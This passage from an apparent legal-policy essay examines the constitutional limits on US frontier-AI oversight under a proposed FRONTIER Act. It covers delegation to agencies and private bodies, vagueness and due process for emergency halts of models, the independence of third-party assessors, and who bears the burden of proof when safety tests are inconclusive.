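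Agencies run a more immediate risk when they define a term without clear permission. In 2010, the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department, but since *Loper Bright* a court would choose the better reading itself. A court could do the same with "loss of control", because the FRONTIER Act neither defines the term nor expressly directs the Under Secretary to define it.

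Another obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. The government would therefore struggle to base a compulsory licensing system for AI on an old statute about something else.

### Giving the decision to a private body

Congress has less freedom to delegate to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers agree on wages and hours that would bind smaller rivals. Four years later, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

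*Consumers' Research* followed the same approach. The court allowed a private company to calculate figures for a telecoms fund because the figures had no effect until a federal agency approved them. It did not matter how readily the agency gave that approval.

Lower courts disagree about whether private bodies may also enforce rules. A 2020 statute lets a private horseracing authority investigate, fine and sue people in the industry under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervision. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional, as Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026) reported. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the statute in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al.* because the FTC has the final say.

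The disagreement is largely about timing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the authority's penalties take effect immediately unless a judge within the agency or the FTC suspends them. The Fifth Circuit thought this review came too late, partly because an accused person might settle first. The Sixth Circuit replied that the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to ask permission. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to step in, and their petitions were still pending in September 2026.

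The FRONTIER Act's verifiers should survive a legal challenge whichever court is right, because they can only recommend and refer. Congress might want to let them halt a model themselves in an emergency, but under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning that power would be at serious risk of being struck down. Requiring an official to confirm the halt within a day would remove most of that risk and take very little time.

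*Carter Coal* is also a warning against letting leading developers write tests that bind their competitors. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the government's testing centre would develop its methods with the companies it measures. This is probably lawful if the centre makes the final decision, but the centre needs enough expertise of its own to disagree with the companies.

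### Vagueness and the right to a hearing

State constitutions set their own limits on what state legislatures can delegate, but the federal guarantee of due process binds both the state and federal governments. Due process requires a law to be clear enough for people to obey and for officials to apply consistently, and courts apply this requirement most strictly to laws that carry criminal penalties.

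A FLOP threshold easily meets this standard if the law explains what to count. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is much vaguer. But under the FRONTIER Act, a developer risks prison only for wilfully violating an emergency order, and the order must describe the dangerous conduct, the restriction and the criteria for lifting it. A law that imprisoned developers simply for releasing a model with an "imminent catastrophic risk" would be far easier to challenge.

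Due process also normally requires a hearing before or soon after the government restricts someone's property. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have weighed what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce mistakes, and the government's need to act. In a real emergency, officials can generally act first and hold the hearing promptly afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act allows.

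The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review for any restriction on an AI model, whichever power the government uses. That scope seems right, because the export letter to Anthropic showed how easily officials can bypass a procedure that covers only one power. The group has been very critical of the Trump administration, but the safeguards would protect developers under any president.

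### Who chooses and pays the assessor

To stop developers from picking lenient assessors, Brundage and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- assessors must disclose their financial ties to developers
- standard contract terms make it harder for developers to shop for favourable assessors
- staff must wait before moving between assessors and AI companies, in either direction
- an "auditor of auditors" can withdraw accreditation, like the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies

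Several people behind these proposals work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they would gain from more auditing. But most of the safeguards they propose would make their own work harder, which counts in their favour.

Disclosure reveals an assessor's dependence on a client but doesn't reduce it, and waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of experts. Taking the choice of assessor away from the developer would do more to reduce that dependence. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee, so Congress could add the cost of verification to that fee and have the Under Secretary assign verifiers. A developer could object to a verifier with ties to a rival.

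The bill would also require a verifier to disclose in its report any significant limit on its access, so readers would at least know about gaps like the ones METR encountered at Anthropic. It would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry and whether there are enough of them.

Developers would not pay government assessors. Khan argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than building a private market. The Federation of American Scientists would instead bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models for the NSA. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would check the agency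 less effectively than the companies.

### When tests are inconclusive

Tests will often fail to show whether a model like Cedar's is too dangerous to use, and the result then depends on who has to prove what. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU makes the provider show that its model is an exception. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports an emergency order. OpenAI's proposal favours the developer, which could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. Khan points out that the rule's strength would then depend on the evaluators' capacity to keep up.

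A simple calculation shows why the burden of proof matters. If a halt would prevent a catastrophe, it is worthwhile when:

p > C ÷ H

A halt is worthwhile if the probability of a catastrophe without it is greater than the cost of the halt divided by the cost of the catastrophe. Suppose that a 60-day halt would cost $200 million and the catastrophe would cost $50 billion, which puts the threshold at 0.4%. The tests suggest only that the probability is somewhere between 0.1% and 2%. Neither Cedar nor the government can then prove which side of the threshold the risk is on, so the halt goes ahead if the burden of proof is on Cedar, and Cedar carries on if it is on the government.

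A 360-day halt would cost $1.2 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if p were above 2.4%. The tests suggest only lower values, so the government would need new evidence to justify the halt.

The developer should bear the burden of proof for an initial short halt, and the government should bear it for any extension. The developer has the model and the records, so it can produce evidence much faster than anyone else. But no test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so it is fairer to require the developer to complete a fixed set of tests under conditions an agency has specified. If the developer withholds results, the time limit on the halt should stop running until it provides them.

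The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, since a provisional order needs less justification than a final one. But the Secretary must defend even the provisional order, and the bill's emergency section includes no power to demand tests or access to the model. So Cedar would have little reason to run a test that might settle the question against it.
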